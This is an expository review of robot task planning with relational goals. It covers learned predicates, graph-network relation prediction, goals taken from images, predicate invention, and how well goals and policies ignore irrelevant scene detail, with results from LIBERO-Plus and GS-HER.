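Engineers usually write the preconditions and effects by hand, but a robot can also learn them. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), a robot explores at random while a network learns symbols for objects and relations. The method then groups all attempts at the same action from the same symbolic state and keeps the most frequent outcome as the action's effect. This makes planning simple but discards rare outcomes, so if a push topples the cup one time in five, the learned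 rule is that the cup stays upright.

Recent work still uses symbolic search. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a robot that builds a scene graph from colour and depth images, translates a conversational request into a goal, and gives both to a PDDL planner. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (2026) treats each whole scene graph as a state, and moving, picking and placing as actions that lead from one graph to the next.

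A symbolic plan such as "pick the cup, place it on the plate" doesn't specify how to grasp the cup or exactly where to place it. It also depends on whoever wrote each action's effects having thought of everything that moves. That's reasonable for lifting a cup, but pushing an object across a crowded table might change a dozen relations at once.

### Predicting relations with RD-GNN

RD-GNN, a relational dynamics graph neural network, learns to predict an action's effects instead of using written ones. *Planning for Multi-Object Manipulation with Graph Neural Network Relational Classifiers* (Huang, Conkey and Hermans, 2022) trains it to predict seven relations between objects after a robot uses one of two skills, pushing or pick-and-place: left, right, behind, in front, above, below and in contact. The network's input is a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a depth camera records, already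 divided into objects.

The network has three main parts. The encoder Φ turns the point cloud Z₀ into a latent graph x₀, with a node for each object and an edge for each ordered pair. The dynamics function δ takes a latent graph and an action and predicts the next latent graph. The classifier Ψ reads a latent graph and gives, for every pair of objects, the probability of each of the seven relations. For a plan τ of H actions, A₀ to A_{H−1}, the planner solves

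maximise over τ: ∏ₖ₌₁ᴴ P(rₖ = gₖ | xₖ)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = δ(xₖ, Aₖ) and x₀ = Φ(Z₀)

Here rₖ stands for the relations after k actions, gₖ is the subgoal for that step, and Ψ gives the probabilities. If a two-step plan has a 0.9 chance of meeting its first subgoal and a 0.8 chance of meeting its second, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The planner has the same structure as the image-goal planners except for the score. Latent distance gives better scores to futures that resemble one particular picture, whereas this product gives equal scores to futures that the classifier rates as equally likely to satisfy the goal.

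The graph lets the prediction for one pair of objects depend on a third. Each node averages the messages it receives from all other nodes before the classifier processes any pair. If the robot pushes the plate, the network can then take into account the cup standing on it. Since the same functions apply to every node and edge, the network also works with different numbers of objects.

The search works much as it does for image goals, drawing 200 samples of each skill per round and keeping the best three. Training took place entirely in simulation, on 39,600 random pushes and placements of blocks, with the true relations as labels.

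Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on 300 simulated actions, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed relations and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. RD-GNN scored 0.906, and a similar network that considered each pair of objects in isolation scored 0.678. When the networks identified the relations from a scan taken after the action, they scored 0.974 and 0.971. The graph therefore made RD-GNN much better at predicting relations, though it barely helped with recognising them.

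Training directly on the relations that the goal uses worked far better than a version that predicted each object's position and calculated the relations from that, which scored only 0.319. The low score is surprising because exact positions and shapes would determine most of these relations, but small position errors may be enough to change a relation such as contact.

In planning tests, success fell for every model as the goal listed more relations, as expected, since each added relation leaves fewer arrangements that satisfy the goal. Success also fell as plans grew from one step to three. The network transferred to real household objects without retraining, but this was tested with only five trials per setting. Someone had to supply the subgoals, and the robot didn't replan after each action. Huang and colleagues doubted that the method would extend to plans of around 20 steps.

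### Later relational planners

*Points2Plans*, whose first author also led the work on RD-GNN, removes some of these restrictions. A language model turns an instruction into a sequence of skills and a relational goal. The planner looks for the skill settings that maximise the product of the goal predicates' probabilities in the final predicted state. Points2Plans learns from single actions and chains them together. After each predicted action, it moves the objects' points in the point cloud and encodes the result again, so errors build up more slowly.

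The planner also uses relations as safety checks. It rejects a plan to grasp the cup if Blocking(bowl, cup) is too likely, and it acts only if the predicted chance of reaching the goal passes a threshold, such as 90%. Huang and colleagues report that *Points2Plans* solved over 85% of long tasks in real-world trials, compared with 50% for the next best version. They ran ten trials of each method per task.

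Both systems learn from relation labels that a simulator provides. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Inside-JEPA*, tried to do without such labels. They gave a latent world model a small set of numbers for every ordered pair of objects and trained it to recover the action from how those numbers changed. For instance, dropping an object into a bowl changes containment, so a number that tracks containment helps identify the action. Training on prediction alone had left the numbers about as informative as those of an untrained network.

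Resani and Shi then gave the model a complete goal, all the relations at the end of a short video, and asked it to rank 65 possible actions. The correct action was in the top five for 43% of goals, compared with 24% for the model trained only to predict and 17% for always guessing the most common actions. This advance is modest because it covers one action at a time in recorded videos of human hands, and reading the goal relations from the numbers still took labelled examples, though about 140 were enough. The method gave no planning advantage on robot recordings. The relations come from boxes drawn around objects in the image, so "inside" means that one box is inside another.

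### Measuring progress

A relational goal is either met or not met, so a planner can't use it to tell whether a failed plan came close. RD-GNN partly avoids this problem because its actions are large. A single pick-and-place can move the cup anywhere within reach, so a few of 200 sampled placements will probably put it on the plate. A planner that chooses small arm movements still has the problem, because almost every short sequence leaves the cup off the plate.

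One remedy is to count how many of the goal's predicates already hold. For a kitchen task with five conditions, the count rises from zero to five, but for the user's one-predicate goal it stays at zero until the task is done. The count can also discourage a necessary step. If the goal is on(cup, plate) and on(plate, napkin), and the cup is already on the plate, the count drops from one to zero when the robot lifts the cup off to move the plate.

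Predicted probabilities give a finer measure. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, write each task as a list of yes-or-no questions Qᵢ with wanted answers Aᵢ* and weights Wᵢ. A vision-language model, trained to answer questions about the future, takes the current image S and a sequence of actions a. The value of the sequence is

V(S, a) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ* | S, a, Qᵢ)

This is a sum, whereas the RD-GNN and *Points2Plans* planners multiply, and the two methods can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan satisfies two equally weighted predicates with probabilities 0.99 and 0.30, and another satisfies each with probability 0.60. The sum favours the first plan, by 1.29 to 1.20, but the product favours the second, by 0.36 to about 0.30. If both relations must hold and their probabilities are independent, the product is the better guide, because near-certain success on one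 predicate can't make up for likely failure on the other.

The sum makes it easy to add questions about intermediate steps. "Is the gripper touching the cup?" separates good plans from bad ones long before any of them gets the cup to the plate. But adding it also changes the robot's goal. If the question has a weight of 0.3 and "Is the cup on the plate?" has a weight of 1, a robot that puts the cup on the plate scores 1.3 if it keeps holding the cup and 1.0 if it lets go. For longer tasks, Berg and colleagues avoid this by checking off subgoals in order.

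The planner predicted answers to questions about the future and used them to score and improve action sequences proposed by an existing policy. In two simulated environments, this raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% and from 45.3% to 76.0%. A rival planner that generated images of the future and then answered questions about them did worse on every task. This result supports predicting the answers directly, but it doesn't compare relational goals with target images, because both planners scored action sequences by answers to questions.

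A probability is only useful as a measure of progress if it changes before the robot reaches the goal. A classifier trained to separate "on" from "not on" could reasonably give every cup off the plate the same near-zero probability.

### Whether relations are easier for people

Huang and colleagues argue in the RD-GNN paper that relational goals are easier for users to specify than images, because a person can easily list the relations she wants but often has to arrange the scene by hand to provide a picture, "obviating the need for the robot". Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *Grounded World Model* that one picture may not be enough, since V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that plans towards images, needs two intermediate pictures as well as the final one for a single pick-and-place task.

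The argument is weaker now than it was in 2022 because image editors can supply the target image. *ImageInThat* (2025) lets people instruct a kitchen robot by manipulating images directly. Relations still have the advantage of being reusable, since on(cup, plate) describes what the user wants even after somebody has moved the plate.

Stating the goal as a sentence instead of an image may not help the robot much. *ForeSay* (2026) compared the two in simulated placing tasks. The robot placed the object safely in 84.1% of trials with sentences and 86.4% with images of the finished scene, a difference well within the margin of error. Images from an older demonstration, with the basket in a different place and no obstacles, did 5.3 points worse than sentences, but that gap could also be due to chance. In the main comparison, the robot was also given the point at which to release the object with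 both kinds of goal, so the sentence didn't have to convey the exact position.

The argument also leaves out the work of defining predicates and naming objects. *Points2Plans* assumes a closed list of predicates, so a user who wants the napkin folded into a triangle can't state that goal if the list doesn't cover it. The user must also use each word as the system defines it. RD-GNN defines left and right from the camera's viewpoint, so a user sitting opposite the camera would have to reverse them. Naming a cup is also awkward if there are two identical ones.

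An interface can hide some of this work. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes Polaris, a tablet program in which people choose predicates from a menu and fill in the objects. In one example, a caregiver wants a robot to bring a resident lunch. She asks for the resident to be alerted first, and then for a full tray to be at the resident's table. A planner works out the actions. But she has to label the trays, tables, rooms and people on the robot's map beforehand.

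Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people and found that a display of the robot's plan helped them write better programs. This suggests that people who state only goals benefit from seeing the robot's plan for reaching them. The study didn't compare predicates with pictures. *ImageInThat* compared pictures with typed instructions in a study with ten participants, but those instructions were steps in ordinary language rather than predicates. Neither study can show that predicates are less work than images.

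Which kind of goal is easier to specify probably depends on how much of the scene the user cares about. For one cup and one plate, typing a relation is at least as easy as supplying an image. But a complete description of five objects using RD-GNN's seven relations has 140 entries (20 ordered pairs × 7 relations), so taking a photograph is easier. Relational goals are quick to write mainly because people leave out most relations, including some they still expect to hold.

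## Getting goal relations from images

The user can photograph a finished scene instead of typing out relations, and software can turn the picture into a relational goal. The software needs a vocabulary of predicates. If somebody has already written one, the software has to find the relations that hold in the picture and decide which of them belong in the goal. Otherwise, the robot has to learn the predicates.

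### Reading relations with a supplied vocabulary

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Robot Programming for Goal-Directed Manipulation in Cluttered Scenes*, built a system in which a user arranges a tray the way she wants it and a camera records its colour and depth. Later, the robot finds the same objects in a different arrangement and has to restore hers. It works in four steps:

1. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object in the goal picture.
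2. A search estimates each object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. It tries many poses, computes the depth image that each would produce, and favours those that best match the real one.
3. Geometric rules turn the poses into four predicates: exist(x), clear(x), on(x, y) and in(x, y). Here clear(x) means that nothing is stacked on x.
4. The robot processes the present scene in the same way, and a planner searches for pick-and-place actions that produce the goal relations.

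The rules in step 3 are simple. An upright object of height h rests on something other than the table if

z − h_table > 0.5h

where z is the height of the object's centre and h_table is the height of the tabletop. A 10-centimetre cup standing on the table has its centre 5 centimetres above it, so the test fails. On a plate that raises the cup by 2 centimetres, the difference is 7 centimetres and the test passes. The software then looks for the object whose top overlaps most with the cup's base when viewed from above. It uses `on` if that object is convex and `in` if it is concave, so a plate with a raised rim might produce in(cup, plate).

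The planner receives the relations but not the poses they were derived from. To place the cup, the robot samples free spots that satisfy the relation and picks one it can reach without a collision. Zeng and colleagues express nearness with a "virtual object", an invisible region attached to a real object. For example, a napkin that must be near the plate has to lie in a region that moves with the plate.

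The robot set the tray correctly in all ten trials, which covered five goal arrangements with two starting arrangements each. The scenes contained four to six objects, including the tray. Ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the robot had a lot of help from a 3D model of every object, a count of the objects present, and a person who inspected its chosen grasps before it moved. But the trials show that a robot can take a goal from a picture without copying the positions in it.

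Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can now replace most of this machinery. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) restricts such a model's answers to a supplied list of predicates and object types, so a planner can use every answer. The paper concludes that these models already identify relations in images well, and that the main weakness of earlier systems was a lack of systematic search.

### Intended and accidental relations

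Even a correct list of the relations in a user's photograph doesn't show which of them she wants. If ten relations hold, she might want any combination of them, so the photograph satisfies 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible relational goals.

Zeng and colleagues put every relation they find into the goal, which makes it nearly complete. This is tolerable with only four predicates, although a goal containing `clear(napkin)` would already prevent the robot from leaving a spoon on the napkin. If the vocabulary included `left` and `behind`, the robot would also have to reproduce the rough layout of the whole table.

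Other systems avoid the problem by taking the goal from language. *UniPlan* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe the starting scene from images but generates the goal from human instructions. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) divides the task the same way.

A user who prefers pictures can supply several. Suppose she lays her table on three mornings and photographs it each time. She wants the cup on the plate and the napkin to the left of the plate. These are some of the relations in her photographs, with directions as seen from the camera:

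| Relation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(cup, plate) | yes | yes | yes |
| left(napkin, plate) | yes | yes | yes |
| on(plate, table) | yes | yes | yes |
| on(lamp, table) | yes | yes | yes |
| behind(lamp, plate) | yes | yes | yes |
| left(lamp, plate) | yes | no | yes |
| behind(napkin, plate) | no | yes | no |

If R(I) is the set of relations that hold in image I, the software can keep only the relations common to all three:

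g = R(I₁) ∩ R(I₂) ∩ R(I₃)

This removes the last two rows but keeps behind(lamp, plate). That relation is accidental, because the lamp's cable only reaches the back of the table. If she later puts her plate at the back, beside the lamp, the robot will move one of them unnecessarily.

Taking more photographs helps rule out accidental relations that vary from day to day. A relation that holds by chance half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in all of three independent photographs and a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all of six. More photographs don't rule out the lamp's relation to the plate, because the cable is always the same length. One photograph with the lamp in front of the plate would rule it out, but the user would have to know to take one.

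Each extra photograph also makes the software more likely to drop a relation she wants. If the software recognises a true relation 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of keeping on(cup, plate) after three photographs but only a 60% chance after ten. Keeping relations that appear in most of the photographs, instead of all of them, would reduce this risk but would also keep more accidental relations.

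If the user also supplies photographs of badly laid tables, the software can look for the shortest list of relations that is fully satisfied by every good table and by no bad one. If the only fault in a bad photograph is that the cup is beside the plate, the goal must include on(cup, plate). If the only fault is that the napkin is on the right, the goal must include left(napkin, plate). No bad photograph makes behind(lamp, plate) necessary, so the software leaves it out. It also leaves out on(lamp, table), although the user does expect the lamp to stay there. To keep that relation, she would have to photograph the lamp on the floor and mark the picture as bad.

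*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) uses this principle to learn rules for building towers in a simulated world. The program searches for compact logical rules that cover all the good examples and none of the bad ones. It needed 243 examples on average to learn every rule correctly, but only 77 when the researchers picked examples that each ruled out more possible rules. Tower rules are more complicated than a list of relations, so learning the relations in a laid table should take fewer examples. However, the program received a suitable vocabulary and error-free scene descriptions.

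### Learning goals from changes

A demonstration shows the scene before and after each action, so software can detect what the person changed. *GOALNET* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses these changes to train a network that infers goal predicates from an instruction. For "put the shelf pillow on the couch", the network should infer that OnTop(pillow, couch) must become true and OnTop(pillow, shelf) must become false.

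If s_t is the set of relations that hold at step t, the training labels are

relations to make true: s_{t+1} \ s_t

relations to make false: s_t \ s_{t+1}

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. The lamp was behind the plate before the user moved her cup and is still there afterwards, so behind(lamp, plate) is in neither set. The network never learns it as a goal.

But looking only at changes also excludes on(lamp, table) and any other relation the user wants that already holds. It can include side effects too, since moving the cup onto the plate may also change whether the cup is left of the napkin. GoalNet filters out side effects by learning from many demonstrations with different instructions and by using a symbolic planner that already contains the effects of each action. The network predicts one relation to add and one to remove, the planner makes these changes, and the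 network then predicts again from the new state.

Sharma and colleagues used 1,117 crowd-sourced pairs of instructions and demonstrations from simulated kitchens and living rooms. On the test instructions, GoalNet reached the goal 55.8% of the time, compared with 37.0% for an earlier method that relied on hand-written features. Training with a simpler simulator that ignored side effects lowered its success rate to 46.8%. GoalNet failed on almost half the instructions even though it received an exact symbolic record of each scene, so choosing the right relations is hard even when perception is perfect.

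### Inventing predicates from the effects of actions

These methods can produce only goals that the vocabulary can express. In predicate invention, a robot creates new predicates from data, usually by looking for facts that explain what its actions do.

*STRIPS-WM* learns from triples consisting of an image, the number of an action and the image afterwards. The numbers come without descriptions, so nothing in the data states that action 12, say, is picking up a banana. Learning has three stages. First, a network compresses each image into a short code. It must be able to predict the next code from the current code and the action, and to identify the action from two successive codes. The distinct codes become the nodes of a graph, and the recorded actions become its links. Second, a solver gives each node a row of yes-or-no values, one per predicate, and gives each action preconditions and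 effects in terms of those values. Third, a classifier learns to predict the values from images.

Many sets of predicates could explain the same graph. The solver ranks them by these criteria, in strict order of priority:

1. The fewest errors in reproducing the recorded outcomes.
2. The fewest exceptions to an assumption that an action never recorded in a state is impossible there.
3. The fewest effects per action.
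4. The fewest preconditions per action.

The researchers also choose the fewest predicates that explain the graph well. Such a set would include "the hand is empty", which explains why the robot never picks up two things in a row, but not the colour of the napkin, which doesn't affect how any action works.

One experiment used 3,000 transitions photographed on a real table, with five movable objects and seven places to put them. The first stage produced 111 nodes for 71 distinct arrangements. The solver merged the duplicates and described all 71 arrangements with 35 predicates. Given a start image and a goal image, the planner found a plan that worked in a hand-built map of the arrangements in every test, compared with 93.5% for a search through the recorded graph. When a simulated arm carried out plans in a similar task, it sometimes dropped an object between two of the places. The learned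 predicates were unreliable in such scenes, and the robot could not recover.

The predicates in *STRIPS-WM* have no slots for objects, so they describe the whole scene rather than relations such as on(x, y). *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that invents predicates with slots. A detector first separates the objects. A language model then generates a candidate predicate and predicts how each of the robot's skills affects it. For HandEmpty, the prediction might be −1 for picking (it becomes false), +1 for placing (it becomes true) and 0 for wiping (no change).

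These guesses replace human labels. If t is the guessed effect, +1 or −1, the predicate classifier should output

before the action: (1 − t)/2

after the action: (1 + t)/2

The guess for placing is t = +1, so HandEmpty should go from 0 to 1. Where the guess is 0, training penalises any change in the output. If nothing in the images changes in the guessed pattern, the error stays high. The language model uses the error as a score to revise its guess.

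A predicate that passes this test must also be useful for planning. UniPred adds predicates one at a time, looking for those that help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with less searching. In a simulated satellite task, planning failed with too few predicates and almost always succeeded with four. Asking for more than four made training take longer without improving the results.

Some useful predicates combine simpler ones. In a table-cleaning task, the robot may wipe the table only when no toy is on it. UniPred derives "no toy is on the table" from the predicate for a single toy being on the table. In simulation, it solved 93.4% of new cleaning tasks, but none without its special treatment of derived predicates.

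On a real table, UniPred learned from 20 demonstrations in which a person controlled a robot arm remotely. It then produced a workable plan from camera images in 92% of trials on new cleaning tasks and 98% of trials on new tasks retrieving objects from clutter. Wang and colleagues also ran the plans on the robot, giving 1 point for success on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person choosing each action for the same robot averaged 0.87 and 0.95. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the robot's perception and motor skills. The evidence covers only ten tasks of each kind, half of which were also training tasks.

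### Distinctions that only the user cares about

Predicates that explain the effects of actions may leave out something the user wants, such as a cup handle that points right. The robot can pick up and put down the cup equally well at any angle, and none of its actions turns the cup on purpose. If two states differ only in the direction of the handle, the same actions are possible in both, and their outcomes differ only in that direction. A vocabulary that gives both states the same values therefore predicts every other outcome as well as one with a handle_right predicate. It is also smaller, so the criteria in *STRIPS-WM* favour it.

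*STRIPS-WM* defines two states as equivalent only if they allow the same actions, lead to the same outcomes and satisfy the same task goals. The last condition accounts for the user's wishes and would keep the handle from being ignored, but the training data contain no goals, so the learner cannot enforce it.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers removed the assumption that unrecorded actions are impossible. In the simulated dinner-table task, the solver still reproduced every recorded transition, but it gave the 101 arrangements only two distinct rows of values, and planning success fell to zero. Restoring the assumption recovers the positions of objects, because a robot can't pick up a banana from an empty place. It wouldn't recover the handle, which doesn't affect which actions are possible.

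The main tests don't expose this problem. The goals in *STRIPS-WM* are arrangements that the recorded actions create, so its predicates have to distinguish them. UniPred needs somebody to supply the goal predicates, and invents only the others that planning requires. Wang and colleagues describe the exact colour of each toy as irrelevant to tidying, but it matters if a user wants the red toys in a separate box. Somebody could then supply colour as a predicate, but the robot wouldn't invent it. They also acknowledge that the quality of the predicates depends on the robot's skills. If the robot could hang cups on hooks, the direction of the handle would affect the outcome, so the robot might well invent a predicate for it.

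The user can instead teach the missing predicate with examples. In *On Learning Scene-aware Generative State Abstractions for Task-level Mobile Manipulation Planning*, Förster, Chung and colleagues propose that she name a predicate and arrange objects in a simulator to show cases where it holds and cases where it doesn't. From these examples, their system learns a classifier for the predicate and a generator that proposes object poses to make it true. A planner needs the classifier to recognise success and the generator to find where to put objects.

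Förster and colleagues tested two predicates, one for an object resting on another among clutter and one for an object inside another. With 20,000 training examples, their best generator produced a valid pose 77% of the time for the first and 64% for the second. For the first predicate, training on 100 examples reached 65% of the best performance, and training on 500 reached 99%. For the second, ten examples reached 76% of the best performance. In a planning test of placing four objects on a cupboard, three of the four learned generators succeeded in all 100 runs, while the best baseline succeeded in 43.

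A program made the examples in these tests, so the tests don't show how well the system learns from people, who may be less consistent. The method suits goals about the cup's handle because the system records each object's orientation and can also record its shape. It wouldn't work for a napkin that has to lie printed side up if both sides have the same shape, because the system doesn't record colour.

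Users can also supply the missing information through spoken corrections. In *InterPreT* (2024), a user can tell the robot that it hasn't reached the goal because the red block is not on the coaster. The system uses this as a labelled example to correct its code for the predicate.

### Supplied and learned vocabularies compared

The four vocabularies that the experiments cover in most detail differ in what they require from people and from data:

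| Source of the predicates | Readability | Coverage | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (Zeng and colleagues) | Ordinary words | Four predicates, plus nearness regions | None for the rules; 8,366 labelled images for the object detector |
| Learned from actions (*STRIPS-WM*) | Numbered facts, such as b12 | Arrangements like those in the recordings | 3,000 to 12,000 transitions |
| Proposed by a language model and trained on actions (UniPred) | Slots show the object types, but names can be opaque | Facts that matter to the robot's skills | 20 demonstrations per real task |
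| Taught by the user (Förster and colleagues) | The user's own words | Spatial predicates with enough examples | Hundreds of examples for the clutter predicate |

Readability matters most when the user has to state or check a goal. In the vocabulary that *STRIPS-WM* learned for the simulated dinner table, picking up the banana from the first place requires b3, b29 and b31 to be true, and b12 and b30 to be false. A user couldn't write a goal in these terms or notice that the lamp was missing from one. The user has to supply a goal image instead, and that image may include relations the user didn't intend.

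UniPred is easier to inspect because its predicates have slots for particular types of object, but it's still unclear from a name like P_toy_table_0 what the classifier tests. Readable names make little difference to the planner. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of skills and known predicates from the language model's prompt, success on new tasks fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long because the model could no longer infer effects from the names.

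Gaps are easier to see in a hand-written vocabulary, where the user can check the list of predicates, than in a learned one. In one plan from *STRIPS-WM*, the robot took 20 actions to do what four could have done, because the recordings lacked one intermediate arrangement. STRIPS-WM also needs new data for new objects, since its predicates don't take objects as arguments. UniPred can apply its predicates to new objects, but its classifiers were unreliable on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds until the researchers trained them on altered copies of the original images. After that training, the classifiers were correct in 97% of test images for InBox and 88% for HandEmpty.

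A language model can also write a readable vocabulary directly. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) generates predicates, action descriptions and a goal from a single demonstration, a written description of the task and a list of action names. It then corrects these over several rounds, because a description can be valid PDDL and still not match the demonstrated task. A model may also miss predicates. In UniPred's real-world tests, an earlier method that relied on a vision-language model to propose predicates did not propose HandEmpty.

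UniPred's division of labour seems the most sensible for household goals. People supply the predicates that define success, since only they know what they want, and the robot learns the other predicates it needs to reach the goal.

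## Whether relational goals ignore irrelevant detail

It is easy to prove that a goal stated as object relations does not depend on irrelevant detail. People who favour such goals often argue that they also free the robot from that detail, but there is much less evidence on whether it still affects the robot's behaviour.

### What it means for a goal to ignore a change

Let T be a change to the scene, such as "slide the lamp ten centimetres to the left and leave everything else alone". It turns each state s into another state T(s). A goal g with goal set S(g) ignores the change, or is invariant to it, if

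s ∈ S(g) exactly when T(s) ∈ S(g)

for every state s in which the change is possible. Such a change never turns a success into a failure or a failure into a success.

The user's goal, on(cup, plate), ignores the lamp's position as long as the test for `on` uses only the shapes and poses of the cup and the plate. Sliding the lamp doesn't change those inputs, so the result stays the same. The same is true of the napkin, the arm's resting place and the lighting. The thirty-one numbers that describe her table don't include the room's brightness, and the test wouldn't use it even if somebody added it. This follows from the definition of the predicate, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

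The change has to affect only the lamp. If the lamp topples and knocks the cup off the plate, the predicate correctly becomes false.

By the same definition, a target image read literally ignores hardly any visible change. However, a planner that accepts any scene within some latent distance of the target will tolerate the lamp sliding slightly. The image does ignore changes that the camera can't see, such as the addition of a sugar lump to the cup.

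A relational goal is certain to ignore a change if every predicate in it does, so each predicate the user adds may make the goal sensitive to another detail. Her one-line goal ignores the lamp because she left the lamp out of it. If she specifies all 140 relations among her five objects, the goal will include the lamp's relations to the plate and will no longer ignore where the lamp stands. Some predicates also depend on more than the objects they name. The predicate clear(plate), from Zeng and colleagues' tray-setting system, becomes false if somebody stands the lamp on the plate. RD-GNN defines left from the camera's viewpoint, so moving the camera can change whether left(napkin, plate) is true.

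Invariance isn't valuable by itself. An empty list of predicates is true in every state, so it gives the robot nothing to achieve. The predicate on(cup, plate) stays true when the cup's handle turns, just as it does when a lamp in the scene changes, even if the user cares which way the handle points.

### From the goal to the robot

The definition covers only the goal set. The robot also needs a way to perceive the scene and a policy or planner to act on it, and a new lamp position can disrupt either. The robot's movements should still depend on where the lamp is, since the arm has to go around it if it stands between the gripper and the cup. The user wants the robot to succeed as often after the lamp moves as before.

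Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how far policies fall short of this. They altered the tasks in LIBERO, where the simulator checks predicates such as On(bowl, plate) without using a camera. New lighting therefore can't change the score of a given final scene, and any loss must come from the policy. The ten policies received camera images and a sentence. These are the success rates of three of them, in percent:

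| Policy | Unaltered | Lighting | Background | Camera view | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |

None of these changes affects the benchmark's predicates, yet OpenVLA nearly always failed in altered light. Fei and colleagues trace much of the difference between policies to a camera on the robot's wrist, which OpenVLA lacks. When they blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. The wrist camera is close to the object, so changes in the room's lighting affect its view less.

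The results with clutter were more encouraging. When Fei and colleagues added extra objects to the scene, the nearest equivalent to a stray lamp, success fell only slightly for five of the policies. It fell sharply when they moved the object the robot was supposed to handle, so the policies may have learned where that object usually was.

Some of the apparent robustness to rewording came from memorisation. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when it received no instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction and the goal from one object to another in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to go after the original object. A policy that has memorised one task per scene will cope well with rewording, but only because neither the wording nor the goal affects what it does.

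Later policies succeed much more often when the arm starts in a new pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success there, compared with 50.3% for the best of ten earlier policies. Its results under altered lighting (86.8%) and with new backgrounds (94.1%) are close to the earlier bests of 91.6% and 92.5%. Its success rate was lower with a moved camera (60.9%) and new object layouts (58.4%), though the layout figure isn't purely a measure of invariance because it mixes irrelevant clutter with moved target objects. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed and 1.1 when the background did, but moving the camera lowered its success rate by 78.8 points to 9.8%. All these policies worked towards the same predicates, so the gains came from the policies and their training rather than from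 the goals.

Details that are irrelevant to a relational goal can also affect perception. Berg and colleagues trained a world model to answer yes-or-no questions about the future. In one simulator, it was right 96.9% of the time in familiar scenes and 88.2% of the time when they changed the background colour, although that colour doesn't affect whether the red block will be on the green one. Predicate classifiers can likewise make mistakes in unfamiliar light, even when the predicate doesn't depend on light.

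### Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling

An invariant goal might still help a robot learn, since it has fewer requirements. In June 2026, Vélez García and colleagues tested this with a training method called Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling (GS-HER).

The method builds on hindsight relabeling, which reuses recordings by treating what the robot did as what it meant to do. Suppose a robot was meant to push a cube to the left side of a table but pushed it to the right instead. The recording can still serve as an example of how to move the cube to the right. In a common form of relabeling, the whole final state becomes the new goal, including the angle of every joint, so the robot learns that reaching the goal means reproducing all of it.

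GS-HER uses the fact that a reached state is a success for every goal set that contains it. A recording that ends with the cube on the right and the gripper open above it is an example of reaching "cube here", "gripper here", "gripper open" and any combination of these. To pick out one such goal set, the method pairs the reference state g with a query q, a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables matter:

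G(g, q) = {s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g}

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the query wipes out that variable on both sides. Real positions never match exactly, so in practice a state s′ counts as a success if

(1/‖q‖₀) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where ‖q‖₀ is the number of ones in the query and ε is the tolerance. This is the average squared error that gave 0.67 for the cup alone and about 400 once the gripper counted too. Variables marked with a zero contribute nothing to the sum, so the goal ignores any change to them, exactly as the definition of invariance requires.

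A single cube task in the study has 28 numbers in its state. That allows 2²⁸ − 1 queries, or about 268 million, and every reached state is an example of success for each of them. Training covers a sample:

1. Pick one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Pick a reference state, often one from later in the same recording.
3. Draw a query. In the main version, 15% of queries mark every variable, 15% mark a scattered random selection, and the rest mark blocks of neighbouring variables.
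4. Use the formula to label the step as a success or not, and train the policy as usual.

The policy receives the query and copies of the current and reference states, with placeholder numbers replacing the unmarked variables in both copies. It also receives the full current state, because it needs the joint angles to steer the arm. So the policy still uses the arm's pose, although the goal leaves it out.

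Vélez García and colleagues tried this with five learning algorithms on simulated tasks. They compared it with goals that require the full state and with goals that contain only the variables that define success in the task, chosen before training. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Tasks | Full-state goal | GS-HER | Fixed task-specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (five tasks) | 24.5 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
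| PointMaze (two mazes) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| AntMaze (one maze) | 55.4 | 49.8 | 80.0 |

In manipulation, GS-HER closed about 84% of the gap between full-state and task-specific goals. PointMaze serves as a control because its state holds little besides the position that defines success. Removing its few nuisance variables made no difference. Together, these results are good evidence that nuisance variables in the goal held the robot back in manipulation.

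AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a location and its joint angles don't matter, fits less well. The task-specific goal raised average success from 55.4% to 80.0%, so the irrelevant variables were hurting performance, but GS-HER lowered it to 49.8%. The average rose to 68.0% when the queries marked meaningful groups of variables instead of arbitrary blocks, likely because the arbitrary blocks seldom singled out the robot's location and so gave the policy little practice with the goal used in the test.

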